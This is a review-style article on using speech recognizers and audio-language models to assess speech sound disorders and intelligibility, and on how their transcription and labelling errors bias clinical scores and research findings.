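Audio-language models can answer a question about a recording without transcribing it first. In *The Sound of Syntax*, Patel, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on children's recordings that they had labeled with a speech-language pathologist. The best F-score was 0.56 on the simplest question, whether the speech was typical or disordered. Diagnostic systems approved by the US Food and Drug Administration usually score 0.80–0.85, according to the paper. When asked to identify the symptom, such as a substituted or missing sound, GPT-4o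 scored 0.51 from the audio and 0.33 from a transcript, which fits the idea that transcription discards evidence of the errors. Nearly every model also did better on boys' speech than on girls'.

Patel and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which transcribes the recording and labels the child's speech disordered if the transcript differs from the prompt. Their results don't seem to support their description of this method as highly competitive. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right for 46.0% of recordings, and its F-scores for the two answers averaged 0.315. A program that gave every child the same answer and was right 46% of the time would also average 0.315 (0.46 / 1.46). Five of the other six commercial entries scored almost the same.

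Qwen2.5-Omni-3B did better, at 73.8% correct, but its average F-score of 0.428 is also close to what it would get by giving the same answer for every recording, if about 74% of its test recordings belonged to one class. Its transcripts had a word error rate of 490%, so very few can have matched the prompt, and the comparison would then label nearly every child disordered.

When Patel and colleagues gave some models example recordings with the expected words, the method of comparing transcripts became less accurate. They suspect that the examples led the models to write the expected word instead of what the child said.

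Moure and colleagues found the opposite distortion in transcripts of adult dysarthric speech. When the prompt described a patient's disorder, some models wrote loops of repeated text that imitated the disfluencies in the description. The share of Voxtral Small's transcripts with a word error rate above 100% rose from 2.6% to 8.3%, though not all of these were imitations. A clinician who describes a patient's disorder to such a model may therefore get a transcript that seems to confirm the description.

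### Writing sounds instead of words

The alternative is a model that outputs speech sounds. For the child in the naming test, it would ideally return "w" at the start of the word, and a program could compare that with the expected "r". Such a model needs training transcripts of the sounds children made, including their mistakes, and it can't rely on likely words to resolve unclear audio.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Usefulness of Automatic Speech Recognition Assessment of Children With Speech Sound Disorders*, tested this approach at a Korean hospital. They took a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on 436,000 hours of adult speech in 128 languages, then trained it further on 93.6 minutes of single words from 95 children with articulation errors. Thirty children aged three to seven, all with a suspected speech sound disorder, named the pictures in two standard tests, APAC (37 words)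 and U-TAP (30 words). Pathologists transcribed the same recordings.

The model's transcripts differed from the pathologists' on 8.4% of sounds in the APAC test and 8.9% in the U-TAP test, while two pathologists working independently disagreed on 5–6%. The main clinical score, the percentage of consonants the child says correctly, matched better, with an agreement coefficient of 0.984 for APAC and 0.978 for U-TAP, where 1 is perfect.

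Agreement was much weaker on mispronounced consonants, which matter most for assessment. Adding up the published counts, we find that the model differed from the pathologists on about 4–5% of the consonants that children said correctly and 27–30% of those they mispronounced. In some of the mispronounced cases, the model detected an error but wrote a different wrong sound from the one the pathologists wrote. In others it wrote the correct sound and missed the error, for example when children left out the "l" in *ttalgi* (strawberry) or the puff of air after the "t" in *danchu* (button).

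Much of this doesn't show up in the overall score, because errors that the model missed partly cancel out correct sounds that it marked as wrong. The average score was about two points higher with the model than with the pathologists (76.7% against 74.8% in APAC). Even so, when scores were compared with age norms, the model's result differed from the pathologists' for eight of 27 children in APAC and two in U-TAP.

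The model did well partly because its task was narrow. The words it was trained on came mostly from the two tests, the recordings came from one hospital, and Kim and colleagues excluded children who were very hard to understand. Unscripted speech is much harder to transcribe by sound, and the best entry in the Pasketti phonetic track still had a character error rate of 25.6%. At that rate, if a child says 100 sounds and mispronounces ten, the software would make about 25 mistakes, more than the child did.

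Even the Korean model's error rates would be a problem when assessing a child with a mild disorder. If the child says 100 consonants and gets five wrong, a model that wrongly marks 4% of the other 95 would add about four false errors, and it may miss one or two of the real ones. A pathologist would have to listen to the whole recording to rule out the false errors and find the missed ones.

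## How do these mistakes change a test score or a research finding?

Most scores are totals or averages over many words, so some of a tool's mistakes cancel out. If a program counts one of a child's words as two and misses the next, the word count is still right. Errors like these raise a score as often as they lower it, so they add random variation without shifting the average, and a longer recording reduces that variation. Other errors depend on who is speaking and push the score in the same direction every time, so a longer recording doesn't remove them.

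Random errors still matter in research because they weaken correlations. Suppose the amount children talk correlates at 0.5 with their vocabulary, and a tool's counts of their speech correlate at 0.8 with the true counts. If the tool's errors are random, a study that uses it will find a correlation of about 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

Errors that depend on the speaker are worse, as an example with one child and one adult shows. In a session, the child says 100 utterances of three words and the adult says 100 of seven. The child's mean length of utterance, a common measure of language development, is 3.0 words. If the software labels a tenth of the adult's utterances as the child's, the mean becomes

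(100 × 3 + 10 × 7) / 110 = 3.36 words

If a child produces 100 utterances averaging three words and an adult produces 100 averaging seven, software that labels a fifth of the adult's utterances as the child's raises the child's mean to 440/120, or 3.67 words. A child with a language delay then looks less delayed. The opposite mistake does much less harm, because if the software gives ten of the child's utterances to the adult, the other 90 still average three words.

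The shift is larger for a child who says little. If the child says only 30 utterances in the same session, ten mislabelled adult utterances raise the mean from 3.0 to 4.0. Mislabelling therefore hides more of a child's delay when the child is also quiet.

### Relationships that the software creates or hides

Researchers often compare how much different family members talk, and the same mistake can create a false correlation between them. Suppose a child vocalizes 50 times an hour however much the adults talk, and the software labels a tenth of the adults' vocalizations as the child's. If the adults vocalize 100 times in an hour, the software counts 60 vocalizations for the child. If they vocalize 500 times, it counts 100, so the child seems to talk more when the adults do.

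In *Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing*, Gautheron, Kidd and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects in home recordings. In 6,638 clips of 15 seconds, human annotations showed no correlation between how often the child wearing the recorder vocalized and how often other children did (−0.01). LENA's labels gave a correlation of 0.07, and the Voice Type Classifier's gave 0.39. The Voice Type Classifier confuses these two groups more often than LENA does, which is consistent with mislabelling having produced the correlation.

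They then built a statistical model in two parts to correct for the mistakes. The first part describes how families talk. It lets the amount of adult speech depend on whether the child has siblings, and the child's own speech depend on age and on how much adults talk. The second part describes the software. If v is the true number of vocalizations by each kind of speaker, and λ is the average number that the software credits to the child for each of them, the expected count for the child is

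n(child) = λ₁v(child) + λ₂v(other children) + λ₃v(women) + λ₄v(men)

Perfect software would have λ₁ = 1 and the other λs equal to zero. The counts for the other three kinds of speaker have equations of the same form. Gautheron and colleagues estimated the λs from 27.6 hours of human-annotated audio, and let them vary between recordings. They then estimated the true amounts of speech that best fitted both parts of the model, given the software's counts in 1,401 recordings of 217 children. This method, Bayesian calibration, gives a range of plausible values for each effect, widened to reflect the software's unreliability.

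The table shows some of the estimated effects before and after calibration. The rows use different scales, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Effect | LENA, before | LENA, after | Classifier, before | Classifier, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age on the child's own speech | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Siblings on speech from other children | 0.64 | 1.06 | 0.58 | 1.14 |
| Siblings on speech from adults | −1.39 | −1.90 | −0.48 | −1.84 |
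| Adult speech on the child's speech in the same recording | 1.16 | 1.19 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

After calibration, both tools indicate that children with siblings hear about 20% less speech from adults. Gautheron and colleagues put the correction at 20–80%, which matches the table if it means the share of the calibrated effect that the original estimates missed (27% for LENA and 74% for the classifier). Before calibration, the classifier's range of plausible values included zero, so a researcher who used it alone might have concluded that siblings make no difference.

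Mislabelled sibling vocalizations can explain the shortfall. If adults vocalize 1,000 times around an only child and 800 times around a child with a brother, the true drop is 20%. But if the software also labels 80 of the brother's vocalizations as adult speech, the measured drop is 12%.

The second row shows why agreement between two programs is weak evidence that either is right. Both original estimates implied that children without siblings hear about 40% less speech from other children. Calibration raises that figure to about 67%, which is more plausible in families where most speech from other children should come from siblings.

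In the last row, the two tools disagree as much after calibration as before. A real link between adult and child speech is hard to separate from one produced by mislabelling, especially if the two are similar in size. The model assumes that the software's error rates don't depend on the child's age, although there is some evidence that the software detects children better after they turn two. It also treats the human annotations as correct, but the annotators sometimes disagreed.

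The method also requires a lot of annotation. Early trials suggested that the model wouldn't work with less than about 28 hours of annotated audio, and annotating 20 of those hours had taken four teams three years. The estimated error rates apply only to the software versions tested, so the much-improved second version of the Voice Type Classifier needs new estimates. Calibration adjusts totals without correcting the label on any single utterance, so a clinician couldn't use it to repair a transcript.

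Gautheron and colleagues suggest simulation as a simpler check. A researcher simulates data in which, say, adult speech has no effect on child speech, adds mistakes at the software's known rates, and runs the planned analysis. If an effect still appears, the same effect in real recordings may come from the mistakes.

### Adding mistakes on purpose

In *Self-Supervised Speech Representations Track Spoken Language Convergence to Adult Models*, Choy, Khan and colleagues (2026) simulated mislabelled clips to test one of their own findings. They had 925 hours of LENA recordings from 34 deaf or hard-of-hearing children, most of whom used cochlear implants. They ran the vocalizations through the encoder HuBERT and measured how far each child's results were from the average for adult women. The distance was smaller for children who had used their hearing devices for longer (standardized coefficient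 −0.50), and for those with larger vocabularies or more accurate consonants.

Mislabelling could affect this result because a woman's clip labelled as the child's will usually be close to the women's average. Choy and colleagues therefore replaced 10%, then 20%, and so on up to 100% of each child's clips with clips of women, men and other children. The relationship with hearing experience weakened steadily and eventually lost statistical significance, but it never changed direction.

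The researchers conclude that systematic labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain the finding, but their simulation doesn't test this directly. It replaced the same share of clips for every child, which makes the children more alike and so tends to weaken any relationship. To create a false relationship, LENA would have to mislabel more adult speech for children with longer hearing experience, perhaps because their voices are more like adults'. A simulation in which the share of mislabelled clips rose with hearing experience would show how large the difference between children would have to be. The researchers also treated LENA's original labels as correct, although it often mislabels children. They say there is no evidence yet that the measure can be used for diagnosis.

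### Which language measures survive a bad transcript?

Speaker labels matter less when a child tells a story alone, and automatic transcripts can be better than what many clinicians use now. Close to half of the speech-language pathologists who analyse samples of children's speech type the words while the child is talking. *An evaluation of expedited transcription methods for school-age children's narrative language* (Fox, Israelsen-Augenstein and colleagues, 2021) compared this method with Google's speech recognizer. The 42 stories came from children aged 7 to 11 with developmental language disorder, a lasting difficulty in learning and using language. Seven pathologists and seven trained transcribers typed six stories each, and the researchers scored their transcripts and Google's against careful ones made from the recordings.

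*An Investigation Into the Feasibility of Streamlining Language Sample Analysis* (Fox, 2021) reports a weighted word error rate of 30% for Google and about 42% for the typists. The typists made more mistakes when children spoke faster, while Google's accuracy didn't depend on speed. The typists were more accurate than Google only for children who said fewer than 75 words a minute.

From each transcript, the researchers calculated the number of utterances, the total number of words, the number of different words and the mean length of utterance. These measures correlated with those from the careful transcripts at 0.87–0.99 for Google and 0.66–0.82 for typing. Google's transcripts gave good scores despite their many wrong words because most of the mistakes were substitutions, which don't change the number of words.

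Substitutions do more damage to measures that depend on particular words. Fox's thesis also describes a program that gives a story 0 to 3 points for each of six features, such as conjunctions, adverbs and verbs of thinking. If a recognizer writes "wrote" for "thought", the transcript loses a verb of thinking. Agreement with human scorers, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.66–1.00 when the program worked from careful transcripts and 0.27–0.62 when it worked from Google's transcripts. A common minimum for automated scoring is 0.60.

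The recordings were also worse in this second test. The first study used only high-quality ones, while the 170 in the thesis came from different devices and some had background noise. The average error rate rose from 30% to 48%. Clinics that record on whatever equipment they have would probably see an error rate closer to 48% from the same recognizer.

Pelfrey, Justice and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the accuracy of automated processing of child and adult language production*, tested more measures in a noisy preschool classroom. Six children wore head-mounted cameras, and people marked who spoke and when. Whisper then transcribed the marked speech, with a median word error rate of 63% for the children wearing the cameras and 30% for the teachers. The table compares measures from these transcripts with the same measures from human ones, over segments of six minutes:

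| Measure | Correlation, teachers | Correlation, children | Error in children's total or average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utterances | 0.90 | 0.98 | +8 |
| Words | 0.99 | 0.93 | +25 |
| Different words | 0.99 | 0.89 | +24 |
| Auxiliary verbs ("is", "have") | 0.96 | 0.79 | +73 |
| Coordinating conjunctions ("and", "but") | 0.95 | 0.50 | +37 |
| Mean length of utterance | 0.95 | 0.27 | −1 |
| Different words divided by all words | 0.81 | 0.26 | +16 |

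All the measures held up fairly well for teachers. For children, the simple counts correlated well with the human ones, partly because some segments contain much more speech than others. A transcript of a talkative segment will have more words than one of a quiet segment, even if many of the words are wrong. Dividing words by utterances removes this difference, and the remaining differences are small enough for transcription errors to hide them.

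Whisper's figure for the children's mean length of utterance is on average only 1% below the human one, but this average gives little idea of how accurate the figure is for one child. Dividing all the children's words by all their utterances gives 3.4 words for Whisper and 2.9 for the human transcripts, so Whisper must have made utterances too long in some segments and too short in others.

The excess of auxiliary verbs is a particular concern because children with language disorders often leave these words out. Whisper wrote 277 auxiliary verbs where the human transcripts had 160. A recognizer that turns "he running" into "he is running" would produce this excess, although Pelfrey and colleagues didn't examine the cause.

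They suggest using the measures with high correlations to follow change over time. This works if the error stays constant. But if Whisper adds fewer false words as a child's speech becomes clearer, the automatic word count will grow more slowly than the child's real output and understate the child's progress.

Estimates of word frequency can be accurate even when much of the speech is missing. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* reports that keeping only the most reliably transcribed 30% of adult speech cut the average word error rate from 51% to 16% on utterances marked by hand. Log word frequencies correlated at 0.94 with those from human transcripts. Researchers can use such a sample to find which words a child hears often, but not how much speech the child hears.

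### Tests in which the words are known

Scoring is easier when the child's words are largely predictable. A child retelling a familiar story can choose the wording but will mostly use the story's vocabulary. *The Evolution of an Innovative Online Task* reports that recognizers customized on many children's retellings had word error rates of 15–20% for five- and six-year-olds.

Liu and colleagues automated a sentence recall test, in which every word the child should say is set in advance. Their software gave the same pass or fail as human scorers for 90.4% of 948 samples. Only one disagreement was a child whom the software passed and people failed, so the other 90 or so must have been the reverse. Nearly all the errors went this way because the software tends to score about three points low. In a screening test, wrongly failing a child is safer than wrongly passing one, because a pathologist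 will usually see the child again, but it adds to the number of children waiting to be seen. Lowering the pass mark by three points would correct the errors only if the software scored every child low by the same amount.

In a reading test, the program checks whether the pupil read each word of a known text correctly. Suppose it rejects 10% of correctly read words and accepts 20% of misread ones. A fluent pupil who reads 95 words correctly and five wrongly in a minute scores 86.5 on average (85.5 + 1). A struggling pupil who reads 20 correctly and 20 wrongly scores 22 (18 + 4). The same error rates lower one score and raise the other, so the difference between the two pupils shrinks from 75 words to 64.5.

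Fox describes a test by Nese and Kamata (2020), who scored 13,766 recordings of 902 pupils in grades 2 to 4. The software's average scores ranged from 83.7 to 106.0 words correct per minute, while those of trained people who scored the recordings ranged from 100.7 to 123.2. Both ends of the software's range were about 17 words per minute too low. We would expect this if the recognizer rejected many correctly read words. People who scored the pupils live came much closer to the trained scorers' averages, with a significant difference only in second grade.

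*Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading in Bambara* (Dembele, Diarra and colleagues, 2026) describes a reading app for a language spoken in Mali, where about 90% of children of late-primary age can't read proficiently. The researchers fine-tuned a speech recognizer on readings by children and teenagers, then tested it on 11 readers and 11 books that weren't in the training data. Fine-tuning cut the word error rate from 42% to 22% overall and from 56% to 29% for children under ten, so the youngest readers would still get the least reliable feedback.

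The researchers also held ten classroom trials in Bamako. In nine of them, the evaluators judged the app suitable for continued use, though they found minor problems in eight of those nine. Every reader was at least ten years old, which left out the age group with the most recognition errors. The evaluators recorded how children used the app and what teachers thought of its word-by-word feedback. The trials are useful evidence for a practice app, because a wrong mark may do little more than make a child reread a word. Using the app's results as test scores would require a different trial, in which trained scorers mark the same readings word by word.

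## Can a recognizer's failures measure how intelligible a speaker is?

Recognition errors distort a child's verb count or reading score, but they can also be useful. If a recognizer trained on typical speech gets 90% of one patient's words right and 40% of another's, people probably find the second patient harder to understand too. A clinic could then use the error rate as a cheap measure of intelligibility.

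The standard way to measure intelligibility is to have listeners who don't know the speaker write down the words they hear, then calculate the percentage they get right. This is slow, and a study needs many listeners because people do better once they have heard the same sentences before. Clinicians usually rate intelligibility by ear, which is faster but less reliable. Tröger, Dörr and colleagues (2024), in *An automatic measure for speech intelligibility in dysarthrias*, propose commercial recognizers as an alternative, since these should make more errors as a speaker becomes less intelligible.

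### Accuracy and comparability

*Automatic Speech Recognition for Intelligibility Assessment in Children With Dysarthria* (Choi, Moya-Galé and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a recognizer's accuracy, which is the share of the intended words it gets right, from its comparability, which is how closely its scores follow those of human listeners.

Suppose listeners understand 90%, 60% and 30% of the words spoken by three children. A recognizer that gets 50%, 35% and 20% of those words right is inaccurate, but it ranks the children correctly, and a simple formula could convert its scores into the listeners' scores. A recognizer that gets 97%, 96% and 97% right would be excellent for dictation, but its scores would be useless for measuring intelligibility because they are nearly the same for all three children.

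Choi and colleagues recorded 20 children aged 4 to 17 with dysarthria caused by cerebral palsy. Each child repeated 14 phrases of four to seven words after an adult. Five recognizers transcribed the recordings, as did 168 adults who didn't know the children, about nine per child. These listeners also used a slider to rate how easy each phrase was to understand. The word score in the table is 100% minus the word error rate, with negative values counted as zero. The correlations are rank correlations.

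| Transcriber | Word score (%) | Correlation with listeners' word scores | Correlation with ease ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 39.0 | – | – |
| WhisperX-large | 48.2 | 0.82 | 0.67–0.69 |
| WhisperX-medium | 46.0 | 0.83 | 0.67–0.69 |
| WhisperX-small | 38.9 | 0.79 | 0.67–0.69 |
| Google Cloud | 30.2 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Wav2Vec2 | 5.6 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

Google's recognizer got fewer words right than the listeners did, but its scores correlated well with theirs. The listeners disagreed among themselves, and the reliability of their average score was 0.865. Even a perfect measure of intelligibility would therefore correlate with that average at only about √0.865, or 0.93, so WhisperX-medium's correlation of 0.83 is close to the highest possible.

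Choi and colleagues suggest using WhisperX-medium to replace listeners' transcripts and using Google to follow a child's progress, since Google's scores correlated best with the ease ratings. With only 20 children, the gap between 0.72 and 0.69 is too small to support that choice.

The correlations also seem to have been calculated across the 280 individual recordings, not the 20 children. With 20 data points, a correlation of 0.28 would arise by chance about one time in five, but the reported probability is less than one in a thousand. Some of the agreement may therefore come from phrases that are easy or hard whoever says them. Averaging each child's scores over the 14 phrases would also remove some random variation, so the correlation across children could be higher or lower than 0.83.

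Wav2Vec2's scores were too low to rank the speakers. One correct word in a seven-word phrase scores 14 points, so an average of 5.6 means that at least 60% of the recordings scored zero. This version of the model was trained both on audio without transcripts and on transcribed recordings, all of adults reading aloud. Choi and colleagues attribute its failure on children with dysarthria to the audio without transcripts, but the adult recordings are a likelier reason.

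For some children, the recognizers' scores differed greatly from the listeners', and the WhisperX models occasionally invented words. The researchers warn that a clinic relying on software alone could miss a child's difficulties and deny the child therapy. Their results come mostly from children with spastic cerebral palsy repeating short phrases in a quiet room. Only 168 of the 586 people who started the listening task finished it, probably because it required installing a sound-meter app to set the volume.

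### Evidence from adults

Earlier studies of adults found similar or stronger correlations. In a 2016 study by Tu and colleagues, cited by Choi and colleagues, a recognizer's accuracy on dysarthric speech correlated at 0.68–0.84 with listeners' ratings of features such as severity and articulation. In a 2019 study by Jacks and colleagues, IBM's recognizer and human transcribers agreed almost perfectly (0.96–0.98) on the speech of people with aphasia or apraxia of speech, a difficulty in planning speech movements. These results support the principle that a recognizer's failures can measure intelligibility, but they are weak evidence about current products because those recognizers are now obsolete.

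Halpern, Tienkamp and colleagues tested the idea in *Towards explainable reference-free speech intelligibility evaluation of people with pathological speech* (2026), using four collections of recordings of people reading aloud. They compared each speaker's word error rate with experts' intelligibility ratings. A negative correlation means errors rise as intelligibility falls. As a check, they also tested speaking rate, which requires a known text but no recognizer.

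| Speakers | Word error rate | Score without a known text | Speaking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Dutch people treated for tongue tumors | −0.90 | −0.89 | 0.59 |
| 54 Dutch people treated for head and neck cancer | −0.85 | −0.84 | 0.40 |
| 50 Spanish people with Parkinson's disease | −0.82 | −0.76 | 0.01 |
| 6 English speakers from TORGO | −0.95 | −0.94 | 0.84 |

The strongest correlation comes from only six people, and their speaking rate predicts the ratings almost as well. The results for the other three groups are more convincing.

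The score in the third column can be calculated without a human transcript. A word error rate for spontaneous speech requires one, and transcription is hardest for the patients who are hardest to understand. Halpern and colleagues instead used a CTC recognizer, the type that relies mostly on the sound, asked GPT-4.1 to correct its output, and counted how many words changed. Less clear speech needs more corrections.

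The corrected text was often still wrong. In the first Dutch group, correction reduced the word error rate only from 50% to 45%. Even so, the amount of correction was informative about intelligibility. This measure probably wouldn't work for aphasia, since a language model would also correct the grammar of a person who pronounces every word clearly.

*Automatic Assessment of Intelligibility in Noise in Parkinson Disease* (Moya-Galé, Walsh and Goudarzi, 2022) compared 20 Parkinson's patients with 20 healthy people of similar age. The researchers mixed each recorded sentence with the babble of ten other voices. Google's recognizer and three listeners transcribed the mixtures, and the researchers counted a success whenever the recognizer scored at least as well as the listeners' average. The success rate was 78% for patients and 82% for healthy speakers, a difference that was not statistically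 significant (P = 0.23).

Google can have the same success rate for both groups while recognizing fewer of the patients' words, if listeners also understand fewer of them. Its median accuracy differed more between the groups than the listeners' did. The measure also counts a recognizer as successful when it does much better than people, which is a flaw if the recognizer is meant to replace listeners. All the patients had mild or moderate dysarthria, so the study doesn't show how Google and listeners would compare on severely dysarthric speech.

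The results also depend on the language. In *Automated Assessment of Word- and Sentence-Level Speech Intelligibility*, Carl and Icht (2025) compared Whisper large-v3 with human listeners on the speech of young adults with Down syndrome, which often affects how people plan and carry out speech movements.

| Speech | Speakers | Listeners' score (%) | Whisper's score (%) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
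| English words | 8 | 56 | 59 | 0.98 |
| Hebrew words | 24 | 80 | 64 | 0.81 |
| Hebrew sentences | 20 | 67 | 27 | 0.48 |

The English speakers ranged from 17% to 81% intelligible, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get. The Hebrew speakers' scores on single words ranged only from 57% to 96%. But Whisper also correctly transcribed only 79% of the words in sentences by Hebrew speakers without Down syndrome, whom listeners understood almost perfectly (98%). A low score from a Hebrew-speaking patient therefore reflects the software's weakness in Hebrew as well as the patient's speech.

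### Mild speech hits a ceiling

Recognition errors increase with the severity of dysarthria, but they are a poor measure of small differences among mildly affected speakers. Whisper made so few errors on the two TORGO speakers with the mildest dysarthria that its error rate could barely distinguish them from healthy people or show an improvement.

In *Validity of Off-the-Shelf Automatic Speech Recognition for Assessing Speech Intelligibility*, Gutz, Stipancic and colleagues (2022) tested Google's recognizer on 52 people with ALS and 20 healthy speakers. Listeners' transcripts were a better guide to severity than the software's, and the software's scores were less reliable, especially for healthy and mildly affected speakers. Gutz and colleagues conclude that the system was inadequate for detecting speech problems early and that clinicians shouldn't treat its score as equivalent to a listener's.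 Carl and Icht cite the study for a correlation of 0.87 between the software's and listeners' scores, while Gutz and colleagues write that the scores were related but not strongly correlated. Even if the correlation across the full range of severity were high, the software could still distinguish poorly among mild cases.

Adding noise to the recordings made the software a better measure of intelligibility, because the recognizer failed more often on speech that it had transcribed almost perfectly without noise. But noise can also hide a symptom. Moya-Galé and colleagues set the babble at a fixed level relative to each voice, with the voice about four times as powerful. Most of their patients complained that their voice had become softer, and scaling the noise to the voice removes much of the disadvantage a soft voice has in a noisy restaurant. Choi and colleagues took more care over loudness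 and required listeners to calibrate their loudspeakers to play each child's speech at its original level.

### Software that outperforms listeners

WhisperX-large got 48% of the children's words right, while the listeners got 39%. The recognizer's higher score doesn't make the children more intelligible to their classmates. Carl and Icht warn that a recognizer that keeps improving will eventually give good scores to people whom strangers can't understand.

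An extreme case is a Czech teenager with severe dysarthria and a permanent opening in the windpipe, for whom Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker*, built a recognizer. They played 25 isolated utterances of one to three words to eight strangers and to four of the teenager's assistants. These are the character error rates:

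| Transcriber | Character error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Strangers | 118 |
| Assistants, average | 71 |
| Personalized recognizer | 57 |
| Best assistant | 42 |

Whisper large-v3 didn't get a single word right in the researchers' preliminary test, so an ordinary recognizer would have given the right impression of how strangers hear this teenager. Training the software on the teenager's own speech made it more useful to them but unsuitable for measuring their intelligibility. The same must be true, to a smaller degree, of any recognizer trained partly on disordered speech.

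People and software can also disagree about which speech is clearer. *ASR ensembling for phoneme intelligibility evaluation of speech anonymizers* (2026) compares programs that disguise a speaker's voice. The program with the lowest word error rate (4.3%) had the lowest score from human listeners (70.4%), while another with an error rate of 5.9% scored 85.2%. The comparison is rough because the listeners judged individual speech sounds and the recognizer transcribed whole sentences. The original speakers were also not patients. Still, the result is a reason to check a recognizer against listeners for each new kind of speech.

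### A new recognizer changes the scale

Tröger and colleagues calculated the same intelligibility score from two recognizers, Google's and Amazon's. The score, developed by the company ki elements, where several of the researchers work, is based on the errors a recognizer makes on a known text and is higher for clearer speech. The Czech participants all read the same passage:

| Czech speakers | Score with Google | Score with Amazon | Agreement (1 = perfect) |
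|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Huntington's disease | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Progressive supranuclear palsy | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| ALS | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

Patients with Parkinson's disease scored higher on average with Amazon than healthy people did with Google. Switching services could therefore make a patient whose speech had slightly worsened appear to have recovered. Agreement was poorest for healthy people and those with Parkinson's disease, whose scores were so close that a difference of a few words could change their order.

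Updating a recognizer can change scores, just as switching suppliers can. In Choi and colleagues' study, going from the small WhisperX model to the large one raised the average score by nine points on the same recordings. A clinic can rescore its old recordings with the new version, but if it has kept only the scores, it can't tell whether the patient or the software has changed.

The score is more dependable when the recognizer stays the same. Patients who read the passage twice in one session got similar scores (agreement of 0.75–0.98). It is less certain that the score measures intelligibility, because Tröger and colleagues compared it with clinicians' ratings of speech impairment, not with what listeners understood. The correlations with those ratings were modest, with absolute values of 0.32–0.46. In *Automatically measured speech intelligibility models bulbar-specific disease severity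 and progression*, Tröger, Rouvalis and colleagues (2026) have since used automatic intelligibility scores to study the course of ALS.

### What a word score leaves out

A therapist can't tell from a falling score what to treat, because weak consonants, a hoarse voice, long pauses or a poor microphone could all cause the drop. Errors in forced alignment may likewise lower a consonant score for reasons unrelated to consonants.

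Transcribing speech as words also hides which sounds the speaker got wrong, as it did for the child who said "wabbit". Yeo, Liss and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Dysarthric Speech Assessment Using Universal Phone Recognition*, give the example of a speaker asked to say "sheep, snake, pram, feather". An ordinary recognizer writes "sleep, sneak, pram, filler", a word error rate of 75%. A transcript of the speech sounds, something like "seep, snate, pram, feller", shows that the speaker replaced "sh" with "s", "k" with "t" and "th" with "l".

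Yeo and colleagues compute three measures from such output. The first is the phoneme error rate. The second counts errors in the features that make up each sound, such as whether the vocal folds vibrate, so "b" for "p" counts as a smaller error than "g" for "p". The third, phoneme coverage, measures what share of the language's sounds the speaker still produces.

They also adjust the measures to each language. Vowel length distinguishes words in Tamil, so the program counts a wrongly lengthened vowel as an error there but ignores length in languages where it doesn't change the word. Such adjustments brought the measures closer to clinicians' ratings of intelligibility in English, Spanish, Italian and Tamil, though each measure benefited from different ones.

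Listeners can often work out a sentence despite wrong sounds, and word error rate doesn't account for this either. *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) proposes a measure that combines similarity of sound, similarity of meaning and whether one text logically follows from the other. On recordings from the Speech Accessibility Project, this measure correlated with human judgments at 0.89, clearly better than word error rate did. For estimating whether a patient's message gets through, such a measure is better than the phoneme measures, which are more useful for deciding which sounds to practice.

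## How far does adapting the tools close the gap?

Developers can train a recognizer further on speech from the people it will be used on, create extra training speech artificially, correct the transcripts afterwards, or have people check the doubtful ones. Further training helps most when the new recordings closely resemble those the tool will process, and a different room, topic or speaker can remove much of the gain. A clinic or school that needs a transcript wants as few errors as possible, but a recognizer can measure intelligibility only if it makes errors on unclear speech.

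### Full and low-rank fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The largest Whisper model has about 1.5 billion of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves them alone and trains a small addition. Many of Whisper's layers multiply their input by a table of weights W with 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns, or 1.64 million numbers. LoRA replaces W with

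W + BA

where B has 1,280 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 1,280 columns. If r is 16, B and A together contain 40,960 numbers, which is 2.5% of W.

*Choosing a PEFT Variant for Per-Patient Dysarthric ASR* (Muller, Tóth and Roberts, 2026) compared the two methods on a Hungarian man with severe dysarthria after a stroke. The researchers started from a Whisper model already fine-tuned on Hungarian and trained it on 33 minutes of his speech.

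| Training on his speech | Character error rate (%) | File to store per patient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | – |
| All weights of the decoder only | 23.0 | 3.1 GB |
| LoRA, attention layers | 13.9 | 63 MB |
| LoRA, attention and feed-forward layers | 12.1 | 115 MB |
| All weights | 11.4 | 3.1 GB |

LoRA performed nearly as well as full fine-tuning with a file 27 times smaller, which matters to a service that stores one model per patient. Training only the decoder, the part that writes the text, left the word error rate at about 50%. Most of the improvement came from changing the encoder, as we would expect if the problem were the man's pronunciation rather than his choice of words.

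The same kind of training can also make recognition worse. LoRA raised the character error rate of another recognizer, Parakeet, from 50.6% to 69.1% on this man's speech. A third, Canary, got stuck repeating phrases, and its error rate reached 191%. Muller and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-ASR on 38,000 Hungarian recordings of other people, which raised its error rate for this patient from 43.6% to 67.2%, although the same recordings had slightly helped Whisper.

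### Gains that stay in one corpus

Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, fine-tuned a small Whisper model on two collections of children's speech and tested it on both. ENNI contains stories that children aged 7 to 12 told from pictures, and MyST is the science-tutor collection. These are the word error rates in per cent:

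| Training recordings | Tested on ENNI | Tested on MyST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 22.2 |
| ENNI, 9.5 hours | 8.8 | 21.7 |
| MyST, 168 hours | 17.7 | 14.6 |

Training on ENNI more than halved errors on ENNI but barely changed errors on MyST. All the ENNI children described the same pictures, so the model could learn the vocabulary of a few stories. The Learning Agency points out that a model can also learn a collection's background noise and its transcribers' habits. In its experiment, fine-tuning cut Whisper's word error rate on MyST from 20% to 14%, but the training transcripts left out false starts, which teaches a model to drop them.

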